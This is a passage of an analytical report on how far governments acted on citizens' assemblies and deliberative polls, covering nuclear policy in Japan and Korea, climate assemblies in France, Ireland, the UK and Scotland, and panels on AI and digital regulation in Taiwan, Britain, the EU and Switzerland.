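In 2012, a year after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japan's government was deciding whether nuclear power should supply none, 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. In August it recruited 285 people from a telephone survey of nearly 7,000 and brought them to Tokyo for a weekend.

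Support for the zero option was 32.6 per cent in the first survey, 41.1 per cent after participants had received the background material and 46.7 per cent after the forum, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. More than half of the increase came before participants met to discuss the issue. Support for the highest option stayed at 13 per cent throughout, and the middle option lost only about a point, so the zero option must have gained mostly from people who had not settled on any of the three. It ended with a clear lead but not a majority.

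In September the government published a strategy that aimed to end nuclear generation during the 2030s. This broadly matched the most popular option but allowed up to ten more years. The cabinet then declined to adopt the strategy and agreed only to take it into account.

The poll's contribution is hard to judge because the government had also received nearly 90,000 written comments, most of them in favour of zero, and large crowds were demonstrating outside the prime minister's office. Ministers could dismiss the comments and the crowds as the work of committed opponents, but a random sample was harder to dismiss. But Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, found that participants in Japan's poll were far less representative than those in South Korea's, that interested organisations played no part in it, and that the government was much less committed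 to the result.

The ruling party lost the general election in December 2012. The new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ordered a fresh review of the strategy, and in 2014 his government adopted an energy plan that called nuclear power an important source of steady supply. In 2015 it set a target for nuclear power to provide 20 to 22 per cent of electricity in 2030, within the range that 13 per cent of the participants had chosen.

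### What a new government could undo

Moon's promise mattered because the participants gave an answer he didn't want. The question had two possible answers, he could carry out either with a single order, and everyone could see within days whether he had kept his word. It would have been much harder to hold him to a promise to respect the participants' wish for less nuclear power, since he could have claimed for years to be keeping it while very little changed.

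But the question was so narrow that participants couldn't vote to finish one reactor and cancel the other, or to finish both on condition that older ones closed sooner. Many apparently wanted something like the second option, but could express that only in a separate question that no decision depended on. The government built the reactors they voted for, but later governments dropped the reduction in nuclear power that was meant to follow.

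Timing also helped the yes-or-no decision survive. By the time Yoon took office, KHNP had been building the reactors for more than four years since the vote, and he favoured nuclear power anyway. Nobody knows whether a government that opposed them would have stuck to the 2017 result. By contrast, Japan's zero target was up to 27 years away, and the government that published it was out of office three months later. Abe had promised the participants nothing and could drop the target by ordering a review.

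No governor hostile to the Texas results succeeded Bush. His party kept the governorship, and the 1999 law survived. By then the companies had also acted on some of what their customers said through signed contracts and working wind farms, which a new governor could not have cancelled by announcing a different energy policy.

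## How much of what climate assemblies proposed became law?

France has carried out about a fifth of its climate convention's proposals as the members wrote them and about half in altered form. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee turned an assembly's short list of broad recommendations into the outline of a climate law. Ministers did not take most of the UK and Scottish assemblies' proposals any further.

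Climate policy is largely a choice between technologies, such as gas boilers and heat pumps, or short flights and fast trains. Unlike South Korea's reactor poll, a climate assembly usually proposes dozens of measures, so a government can adopt some and drop the rest. Pfeffer cites a tally of 20 national and more than 170 local climate assemblies, mostly in Europe. These assemblies' results are the best documented of any mini-publics on technology, because researchers have tracked what happened to each recommendation from several of them.

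### How the French convention worked

In November 2018, protesters in yellow vests began occupying roundabouts across France. They objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, which they thought unfair to the poor, and to a lower speed limit on rural roads and tax cuts for the rich. The following April, President Emmanuel Macron announced that randomly chosen citizens would work out how to cut emissions. The target was a cut of at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, to be made "in a spirit of social justice".

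The organisers drew 150 members by lot, with quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and employment. The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. The convention cost €6.7 million, as Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues report in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022), and was the largest climate assembly until then.

Most assemblies leave the drafting of laws to officials. The French government wanted measures it could put straight into a bill or a decree, so it gave the members technical experts and a committee of lawyers. The members worked in five groups of about 30, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. The lawyers then turned many of the groups' proposals into legal texts, and members could reject any text that seemed to distort their meaning. The 68 members who took part in this check rejected 5 of the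 95.

This much help could have made the proposals the experts' own. Giraudet and colleagues, who were among 30 researchers allowed to watch the sessions, concluded that the organisers strongly influenced how members approached the subject but left them free to choose. The members even took the carbon tax off the agenda.

Courant (2021), one of those researchers, was more critical. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* reports that groups of about five people drafted the measures and that the full convention had little time to discuss them, so most members voted on measures they had not examined. An official from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole convention, while a speaker from a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had five.

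The members adopted 149 proposals. Those listed in Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* include large changes to housing and transport, bans on heated patios and on advertising for large SUVs, a halving of pesticide use by 2030 and a new crime of "ecocide".

### From "without filter" to the 2021 law

Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to a vote in parliament, a referendum or direct application by the executive. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) points out that this could have meant either that he would adopt the proposals as they stood or that the members had to make them precise enough to adopt. In the letter setting up the convention, the prime minister promised only a public response, and a French president cannot oblige parliament to pass anything.

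Macron refused three proposals: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and a new passage in the preamble to the constitution stating that rights and freedoms should not compromise the preservation of the environment. Only about 60 per cent of the members had voted for the speed limit. Macron committed to carrying out the other 146 proposals, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. Ministries then negotiated over the details with industry, lobbyists and the members. When critics accused Macron of breaking his word, he replied that he did not have to treat what 150 citizens had written as "the Bible or the Koran".

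Parliament adopted the Climate and Resilience Law on 20 July 2021. The government put other measures into decrees, budgets and its plan for economic recovery after the pandemic.

The law often dealt with the subject of a proposal but required less than the members had asked for. They wanted to make ecocide a crime, but parliament created a less serious offence of that name, limited to grave and deliberate pollution. They wanted to oblige owners to renovate badly insulated homes. Parliament instead barred landlords from letting the worst-rated homes, in stages from 2025, and the state continued to offer subsidies to owner-occupiers. The members also wanted to ban advertising for products with a high carbon footprint in general, but parliament banned it only for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting new cars.

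The members had also proposed adding to Article 1 of the constitution that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and biodiversity and the fight against climate change. In December 2020 Macron said he would hold a referendum on it. Both houses of parliament first had to agree on the wording, but the Senate objected to "guarantees" because it might oblige the state to achieve results and not merely to try. The government gave up on the referendum on 6 July 2021.

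The members could have asked for referendums on most of their other proposals but voted not to because, according to Verfassungsblog, they feared voters would reject the proposals. Courant cites studies suggesting that the public would have approved almost all of them, and reports that some members came to regret their vote. But Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention had won little support among the wider public. These findings may both be right, since people can like a measure in a survey without caring about the body that proposed it. But a survey doesn't reliably show how a referendum would have gone after a few months of campaigning against higher costs.

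### Why the French counts differ

Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) made the most thorough count, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*. They found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in modified form. Of 149 proposals, that would be about 30 and 76. They conclude that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. Courant's count, published in June 2021, was much less favourable.

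| Count | Accepted or implemented as written | In modified form | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Part of the difference is due to timing. Courant had to judge a bill that parliament was still debating, along with the measures ministers had already taken. For example, the members had proposed a tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kg, and Courant notes that the climate bill left it out. But parliament had put a weight tax in the budget the previous December, to start in 2022 for cars above 1,800 kg, and it lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg in 2024. A researcher who looked only at the bill would have seen a rejection, while one who looked a few years later would have seen a weaker version of the proposal.

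The counts also depend on how much a proposal can be changed before a researcher no longer counts it as implemented. In *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?*, Bourdeaud and Ollivier, who are activists for democratic reform, apply a strict test and judge that the government effectively implemented only 15 proposals, about a tenth. A stricter judge would find most to dispute in Averchenkova and colleagues' "modified" category, because it makes up more than two thirds of the proposals they count as at least partly implemented. Their study was commissioned by the European Climate Foundation, which funds work on climate policy, and published by a network that promotes good practice in climate assemblies.

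When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government 3 out of 10, judging an unfinished bill against the promise of no filter. Anyone who expected parliament to vote on the text as written had reason to be disappointed by a modified version, even if it was more than most assemblies get. Graham Smith, one of Averchenkova's co-authors, says in Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope* that ambitious measures often take years to become policy, and that the members' expectation of faster results contributed to their sense of failure.

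None of these counts is weighted by how much each measure would reduce emissions. Refusing to make owners renovate their homes counts the same as refusing to ban heated patios, although buildings are one of France's largest sources of emissions. The members' mandate was to reach a 40 per cent cut, so a government could have adopted most of their proposals and still missed that goal by leaving out the most effective ones.

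Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. This is understandable after the yellow vest protests, since subsidies cost the treasury money but provoke few protests. The government was also more responsive to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. The lawyers' work may have helped, because a ministry can adopt a draft article more easily than a general aim. But members may also have been vague where the subject was difficult or they disagreed, and in those cases better drafting would not have made the government more willing to act.

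The study offers some evidence that ministers did more than pick out what they already wanted, because several recommendations had played no part in the established political debate before the convention. But the 71 per cent measures the overlap between the recommendations and policy, and does not show that the convention caused it.

### The limit on short flights

The convention's best-known proposal was to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes a train could cover in less than four hours. That would have included Paris to Marseille, which takes about three hours by train, according to AFP's *French short-haul flight ban comes into force* (2023). After the Air France-KLM group and some regions objected, the threshold came down to two and a half hours, according to Airways' *France Introduces Short-Haul Flight Ban*.

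Parliament put the shorter limit into Article 145 of the climate law but allowed exemptions for services that mainly carried connecting passengers or counted as low-carbon. Some airlines then asked the European Commission to examine whether the ban was legal, and the Commission accepted the ban in December 2022. The government published the detailed decree on 23 May 2023, almost three years after the convention's vote.

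Under the decree, the ban applies only if trains run early and late enough for a traveller to spend more than eight hours at the destination in a day. Service-Public.fr, the government's information site, lists three routes that met the conditions, from Paris Orly to Nantes, Lyon and Bordeaux. Airways says the government had originally earmarked eight.

Flights from Charles de Gaulle, the busier Paris airport, could continue because the decree counts only trains from the airport's own station for that airport, not the more frequent trains from central Paris. La Grande Conversation's *Le rail contre l’avion ou comment un décret peut stériliser une loi* (2023) argued that officials had used every possible means to narrow the law, and that people could still fly from Paris to all three cities.

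Air France had stopped flying the three routes from Orly in 2020 as a condition of its pandemic rescue package, according to Quartz's *France has banned short-haul domestic flights*. The government announced that condition, with the same threshold of two and a half hours, in spring 2020, before the convention's final vote, though ministers may have known what its transport group was drafting. Left-wing and green members of parliament had also proposed a similar ban in 2019. The convention probably made the idea harder to drop. The law did not cause the original closures, but it did stop other airlines from taking over the routes.

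The effect on emissions was tiny. IATA's *French domestic flight bans and carbon emissions reductions* puts the three routes at about 4 per cent of domestic flights and cites *Le Monde* newspaper's estimate that closing them cut transport emissions by 0.12 per cent. IATA represents airlines and does not want other countries to copy the ban, but the estimate is plausible. The French government says domestic flights produce no more than 4 per cent of the carbon dioxide from transport. If the three routes produced 4 per cent of that, closing them would cut transport emissions by at most 0.16 per cent.

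The decree was to apply for only three years, until May 2026, with an evaluation after two. The flight limit formally counts as one of the convention's proposals that France implemented in modified form, but a four-hour limit without these exemptions would have been a very different policy.

### What Ireland's parliamentary committee added

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, better known for its work on abortion, spent two weekends in autumn 2017 considering how the state could make the country a leader in tackling climate change. Its 99 members made 13 recommendations, each supported by at least 80 per cent of those voting. They wanted an independent body with new legal powers to put climate change at the centre of policy. They also supported higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, and spending at least twice as much on new public transport as on new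 roads.

These recommendations were much less detailed than the French ones. Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* (2021) uses Ireland to argue that assemblies without enough time struggle to reach concrete conclusions, and the Irish assembly had only four days for all of climate policy. But unlike the French parliament, the Irish parliament set up a special committee to consider its assembly's report. The committee, created in July 2018, had members from both houses and all the main parties.

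The committee held hearings for about six months and reported in March 2019, supplying much of the detail that the assembly had left out. The assembly had called for a powerful independent body, and the committee responded by proposing a new climate law with a target for 2050 and five-year limits on national emissions, known as carbon budgets. A stronger expert council would propose the budgets, and a permanent parliamentary committee would question ministers about them. The assembly had supported higher carbon taxes without naming a rate, and the special committee proposed €80 a tonne by 2030, over the objections of Sinn Féin and the radical left.

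The special committee did not take up the tax on farm emissions, although 89 per cent of the assembly had voted for it. Agriculture produces more than a third of Ireland's greenhouse gases, and few politicians outside Dublin want to quarrel with farmers. Unlike the assembly's members, the committee's members would have to face voters again.

The government's Climate Action Plan of June 2019 accepted the carbon budgets, the stronger council and the €80 target, and promised legislation. The resulting Act, in July 2021, committed Ireland to a climate-neutral economy by 2050 and required the first two carbon budgets to cut emissions by 51 per cent between 2018 and 2030. By then parliament had also legislated to raise the carbon tax each year, to €100 a tonne by 2030, which was more than the committee had proposed.

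Parliament created the special committee to deal with the assembly's report, so the assembly clearly caused this one step in the sequence. Without the assembly, the parties would have had less reason to spend six months working out a common position, and the 2019 plan might have come later or been weaker.

The assembly's part in the 2021 Act is harder to establish. Schoolchildren went on strike over climate change in March 2019, and the Green Party did well in local and European elections that May. In June 2020 the Greens joined the government, and the 51 per cent target came from their coalition agreement. The following month the Supreme Court struck down an earlier national climate plan because it was too vague. The coalition agreement also promised two euros for new public transport for every euro spent on new roads, the ratio the assembly had recommended. But the Greens had wanted to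 move money from roads to public transport for years, so the assembly may have contributed little more than the ratio.

### Climate Assembly UK

Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020. Parliament had already committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, so the members had to consider how to get there. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the French convention had nearly ten times the budget and served as a "political chamber", while the British assembly's job was to inform one. No minister had promised to put the British proposals to a vote.

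The assembly reported in September 2020. Two months later the government brought forward the end of new petrol and diesel car sales to 2030, within the range of dates that most members had supported. However, ministers had been consulting on bringing the date forward since February, before the assembly finished meeting, so the match is weak evidence that the assembly influenced the decision.

The government moved away from the assembly's recommendations on flying. Four fifths of the members had supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. In its 2021 budget, the government created a higher rate of passenger duty for the longest flights but halved the duty on flights within the UK. It did not introduce a charge for frequent flyers. Most members had also wanted to ban sales of new gas boilers by 2035 at the latest. The government adopted this as an ambition but did not make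 it law.

The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, drew on the assembly's findings, including those on what changes in diet and travel people might accept, when it advised ministers in December 2020 on how far emissions should fall by 2035. The government accepted the committee's headline target of a 78 per cent cut from 1990 levels. But it said in the same announcement that it had based the target on its own analysis, would not follow each of the committee's policy recommendations and would leave people free to choose what they ate. The assembly's views on meat and dairy therefore reached official advice, but ministers rejected them.

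Ecologic Institute concludes from the British case that assemblies have little chance of affecting policy without enough political backing. The six committees could publicise the results and question ministers about them, but they did not control taxes or departments.

### Scotland's 81 recommendations

Scotland's assembly had a firmer legal basis because the Scottish Parliament had required it in a climate law, which also obliged the Scottish Government to respond. Between November 2020 and March 2021, 106 members met online over seven weekends and wrote 81 recommendations. The government's reply was 162 pages long.

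Einhauser's (2025) master's thesis, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, used the same method as Pfeffer and co-authors in Berlin. Of the 81 recommendations, 64 were more ambitious than existing policy, but Einhauser could not show that any of them had changed a decision.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number (of 81) |
|---|---|
| The government did not take it up | 30 |
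| The policy already existed or would have come anyway | 10 |
| Some parts already existed and the government did not take up the rest | 22 |
| The evidence was too uncertain to classify | 19 |

The proposal for "resource libraries", where people could borrow tools and equipment, shows why some cases stayed uncertain. After the assembly, the government set a goal of more than 100 such libraries by 2025 and said it was responding to the recommendation. But its 2016 strategy had already included centres for reuse and repair, and a charity network was developing a similar proposal in late 2020. One interviewee also said that, before the assembly met, the government had planned to include the libraries in a bill.

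The evidence is limited because Einhauser's 53 interview requests led to only six interviews and two survey responses, and one person did all the coding. All six interviewees came from the assembly's secretariat, its supporting bodies or its academic monitoring team, so they had little reason to play down its influence. Yet one of them, the Scottish Green Party's representative on the body that advised the assembly, could not think of any recommendation that had become policy or law and was not already in preparation.

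Many proposals had problems before they reached a minister. Members had heard too little about existing policy, so they sometimes recommended what the government was already doing. Another 36 recommendations were wholly or partly outside the Scottish Government's powers. Two interviewees thought the Scottish Government could have done more anyway, and one suggested it had used the UK government as a scapegoat.

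The remaining recommendations went to a government that had not asked for them. Parliament had created the assembly after a Green amendment, and some of the civil servants dealing with it wanted nothing to do with it. The recommendations also concerned ministers outside the climate department, who had not expected to answer them. A proposal on planning law, for example, had little chance if the government had no planning bill due. Hardly anyone outside government was pressing for action either, because the online meetings attracted little media attention and environmental groups found many of the proposals too vague or timid.

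The assembly as a whole may have had some influence. In August 2021 the governing Scottish National Party agreed to share power with the Greens. The Green interviewee said the assembly had strengthened the party's position, since its negotiators could argue that "it's not just the Greens saying this", and doubted that the two parties would have reached an agreement without it. The same interviewee thought the assembly had also influenced the government's heating strategy that October. Einhauser considers both effects likely but not certain. The power-sharing arrangement collapsed in 2024, largely because the government had abandoned its emissions targets.

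### What the counts leave out

CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy. That conclusion is closer to the Scottish evidence than to the French figure of 71 per cent, but the French and Scottish studies measured different things. If Einhauser had counted only matches between recommendations and policy, at least 32 of the 81 Scottish recommendations would have qualified as wholly or partly implemented. Pfeffer's comparison of six assemblies, including the French one, also found that causal influence on decisions was the exception.

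*The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 articles on mini-publics about climate change and energy. It found gaps in the research on whether these exercises make policy fairer or governments more accountable. It also found too little research on how they affect people's thinking or the expertise and resources available for climate policy.

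Machani and colleagues also used interviews and an analysis of the recommendations to compare how far Belgium, Ireland and Sweden had made mini-publics a regular part of their climate policy. The connection to government varies widely in these countries. Brussels has had a permanent climate assembly since 2023, and the regional government has promised to report back on what it does with the recommendations. In Sweden, researchers organised the first national climate assembly in 2024, so no minister had set its question or agreed to act on the answer. Machani and colleagues conclude that mini-publics need strong links to committed politicians, effective communication and a clear purpose. Ireland's special committee provided such a link to politicians in 2018.

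The lack of research on fairness matters especially for France, where the convention's members had to find socially just measures because the carbon tax had failed on that point. The share of their proposals that became law does not show whether poorer households ended up paying less than they would have under the tax.

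## Have governments acted on citizens' panels about AI and digital technology?

Governments have acted on several of these panels, but mostly where they had already decided to act or where agreeing required little of them. The panel most likely to have affected a law was in Taiwan, where 447 people met online to discuss AI and false information. Less than four months later, in July 2024, the legislature passed a law that makes online platforms verify who pays for advertisements. However, the digital minister had announced that measure a few days before the panel met. British and EU officials used panels' findings in guidance and in a strategy, neither of which created new legal duties.

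### Taiwan's online assembly

By autumn 2023, criminals were using the names of famous people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to advertise fake investments on social media (Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, commissioned a national discussion of how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people see online. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it with Stanford University. Stanford's page *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four questions, the first of which was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely.

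The event was a deliberative poll, though the ministry calls it a citizens' assembly, and it produced no joint recommendations. The ministry's account, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages from 111, the government's official number, and received 1,760 valid replies. They then drew a sample from the respondents by sex, age and region.

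On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, the participants met online in 44 groups of about ten for two sessions. Twelve groups consisted of people who worked in the digital industry. Stanford's software moderated the groups, managing speaking time and prompting quieter members to talk. Each group sent questions to a panel of eight experts.

The sample was far from typical of Taiwan's population. Of the 436 people who completed both surveys, 88 per cent had at least a college degree and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 per cent of the workforce. The organisers weighted the results by sex, age and region, but this does not correct for the skew in education.

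| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

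Support for disclosing algorithms fell by more than 25 percentage points, so the discussion changed some minds. Otherwise, participants became only slightly more cautious about measures that nearly all of them had supported from the start.

The published results include no question on whether platforms should verify advertisers or compensate people who lose money to a fraudulent advertisement. The closest item is a remark that the groups leaned towards giving each user a unique anonymous digital ID. In April, Tang met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them that participants wanted platforms to offer reliable verification, for example through digital signatures, to help users tell which content was genuine (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*).

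### What the minister had already planned

The law's two main ideas predated the assembly. In April 2023 the Cabinet approved a bill on investment advertisements (summarised in Tseng and Huang, *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to “Three Anti-Scam Laws”*). It required platforms to name the advertisers and their sponsors, and to remove illegal advertisements once they knew about them or share liability for the victims' losses. By that October the police were enforcing the removal rule, with a fine of NT$120,000 (about US$4,000) for each advertisement still online after 24 hours.

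Facebook had been checking the identity of political advertisers in Taiwan since 2019. A few days before the assembly, Tang told American visitors, "Starting this year, we're going to roll it out to all advertisements". Tang also wanted to extend platforms' liability from investment fraud to "each and every harm", according to the transcript, *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*. The assembly would help show what people in all parties thought proportionate. Tang planned to tell the department responsible for the anti-fraud law that the public already wanted it, "so please pass it as ASAP".

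On 30 April the legislature amended the law on electronic signatures (Fan, *The Third Reading of the Draft Amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act*). In May the Cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill that would make platforms verify and disclose the identity of all their advertisers (ECCT, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*, 2024). Foreign platforms would also need a legal representative in Taiwan. Those that had none, or ignored an order to remove an advertisement, would face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million and, for severe breaches, bandwidth limits (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). The legislature passed the act on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024).

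Tang has since given the assembly much more credit, saying that over 85 per cent of participants were happy with a bundle of three policies and the rest could live with it. "So, it became law", Tang said, within two months. The published figures don't quite support this. Support meant a score of 6 or more out of 10, so the 14.5 per cent who didn't support the proposal on fines were neutral or opposed. The Cabinet's bill took about two months, but the act took longer.

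The assembly may have helped both laws pass faster. No party had a majority in the legislature, and Tang credits the package shown to legislators with getting the laws through without the usual cooling-off period. This is plausible, because legislators have less reason to delay when they hear that nearly nine in ten citizens want platforms fined. But Tang organised the assembly and promotes the method abroad, and legislators already had reason to hurry because fraud was a prominent public complaint. Testimony from opposition legislators would be much better evidence than Tang's account.

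If the assembly changed the content of the act, it most likely did so in a rule on AI-generated likenesses. Platforms must require advertisers to disclose when a person's likeness in an advertisement is a deepfake or otherwise made with AI, and the advertisement must carry a clear notice, as Winkler Partners explain in *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. This resembles a proposal that participants voted on. But support for labels was already 92 per cent before participants discussed them, and the ministry says only that the rule is in line with public expectations, not that the assembly led to it. A case record by Liu (2024), *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, revised five months after the act passed, lists changes in participants' knowledge and attitudes as the event's impact and doesn't mention a law.

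The act seems to have had some effect. Tang cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent, and told Melbourne Asia Review, in *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, that no deepfake advertisements were left on Facebook or YouTube in Taiwan. But online fraud in general has not disappeared. In May 2025 a legislator complained that 90 per cent of online scam messages still came from Facebook, and the digital ministry was fining its owner, Meta, over two advertisements (Taipei Times, 2025). The minister said Meta had complied with the law in the other cases police reported.

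### Guidance in Britain

In early 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester considered what explanation people should get when an AI system helps make a decision about them. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, co-commissioned the juries while it was writing guidance on this question with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body.

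Jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, the most accurate of which was the hardest to explain. They chose between them in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, screening job applicants, and deciding whether to offer an offender a rehabilitation programme. They preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but in the other two they valued explanations at least as much, partly because a rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time and people can spot bias more easily in a system they understand.

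In June 2019, the ICO and the Turing Institute reported that one of the main lessons from this work was the importance of context. They published their final guidance in May 2020. The following points in the guidance are closest to what the jurors said.

| What jurors said | What the guidance tells organisations |
|---|---|
| The need for an explanation depends on the kind of decision | Consider the setting, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience |
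| In medical decisions, accuracy matters most | When a decision is urgent, give priority to explaining its consequences and how safe and reliable the system is |
| The public needs more education about AI | Little, because the guidance is for organisations that use AI |

The juries probably affected what the ICO emphasised, because it had helped to commission them for this purpose and reported their findings before drafting the guidance. The government had already asked for the guidance, so the juries did not cause it to be written. The ICO also consulted companies and researchers, who could have told it that a hospital and an employer need different explanations. The law limited how far the ICO could follow the jurors' preference for accuracy over explanations, since hospitals have to comply with data protection law even if patients would do without an explanation. The guidance is not a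 statutory code, so organisations can meet their legal duties in other ways.

### A strategy in Brussels

In 2023 the European Commission brought together a panel of about 140 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to recommend what the EU should do about virtual worlds, the computer-generated environments that companies were then promoting as "the metaverse". The panel met over three weekends between February and April and made 23 recommendations. The Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds on 11 July, less than three months later.

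Several of the panel's recommendations correspond to commitments in the strategy. Panel members wanted training for people who would work in virtual worlds, and the Commission said it would work with member states to develop these skills. They also wanted easily accessible information for the public, and the Commission promised a "citizens' toolbox" by early 2024. The Commission also said it would promote guiding principles taken from the panel's recommendations.

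The principles are the clearest case of the panel's influence, because the Commission could not have promoted them without the panel. But the principles committed the Commission to very little. Members had also asked for labels or certificates to show which applications were safe and trustworthy, but the strategy contained no new legislation, so it created no binding labelling or certification scheme. The Commission had announced an initiative on virtual worlds in September 2022, before it selected the panel, and would almost certainly have included something on skills even without the panel.

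Even so, the panel had one advantage over most panels on AI, because its recommendations arrived while officials were still writing a document that its commissioner was about to publish on the same subject.

### Panels with little documented effect

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI finished too late to affect the EU's AI Act, the most important law on its subject. Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024 and brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. They finished in April. Negotiators had settled the act's contents the previous December and the European Parliament had approved it in March, so only the Council's final approval remained. The panel could still have influenced how Belgium applied the act or what the EU did next, but no documented change in law or policy has followed from it.

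In Canada, citizens' assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In February 2024 the government introduced an online harms bill that would have created a Digital Safety Commission and a Digital Safety Ombudsperson. The close match is weak evidence that the assemblies influenced the bill, because ministers had already proposed a digital safety commissioner in 2021 and had since consulted a group of experts. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

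The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly of November 2025 with the University of Geneva and paid for it together with a foundation. No government commissioned it. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to take part. The organisers selected 40 members by criteria including age, sex, education and political orientation, and the members met for four days over two weekends.

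They made 20 proposals, about half addressed to policymakers and the rest to society at large. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to check whether AI users follow ethical rules, and a label for work made by humans. They also proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Other proposals, such as more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people meet face to face, relate only indirectly to AI policy.

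One proposal shows a risk of leaving such exercises to universities. Members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Marcel Salathé, the head of the EPFL centre, had been one of the main experts to address them, and their view of AI became more favourable over the course of the assembly. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the proposal may simply reflect their trust in universities, which Swiss survey respondents shared. But a finance minister could reasonably discount a request for research money from an assembly that researchers had organised.

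EPFL calls the results a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion. Two members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, spoke to the assembly on its first day, but no authority had agreed to respond, and the documented outcome so far is a report.

It is too early to judge what the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience has changed. About 150 people from across the EU finished their work on 22 November 2026 and gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. They had discussed AI, social media safety, information integrity, civic education and crisis preparedness. Because these topics are so varied, the Commission will probably be able to point to several actions that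 match the recommendations whatever it does, so researchers would do well to record its existing plans now.

### Calls for new assemblies

An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. The recommendations do not oblige the government to set one up, but the Irish climate assembly showed that parliament can make good use of one.

A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is calling on governments to include citizens' deliberation in international talks. Its target is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 together with an international scientific panel (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign proposes combining community assemblies, which would bring local experience into the discussions, with deliberation at global level. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace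 Institute, a British research body, and an organisation that runs global citizens' assemblies. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Dialogue later that month.

This would give citizens access to a forum where governments talk, but the Dialogue exists to build agreement and does not make binding rules. For a citizens' recommendation to take effect, the participating governments would therefore have to accept it and then each win political support for it at home.

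### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Eleven days later the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, by then Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued that agreement alone would not enable these companies to slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

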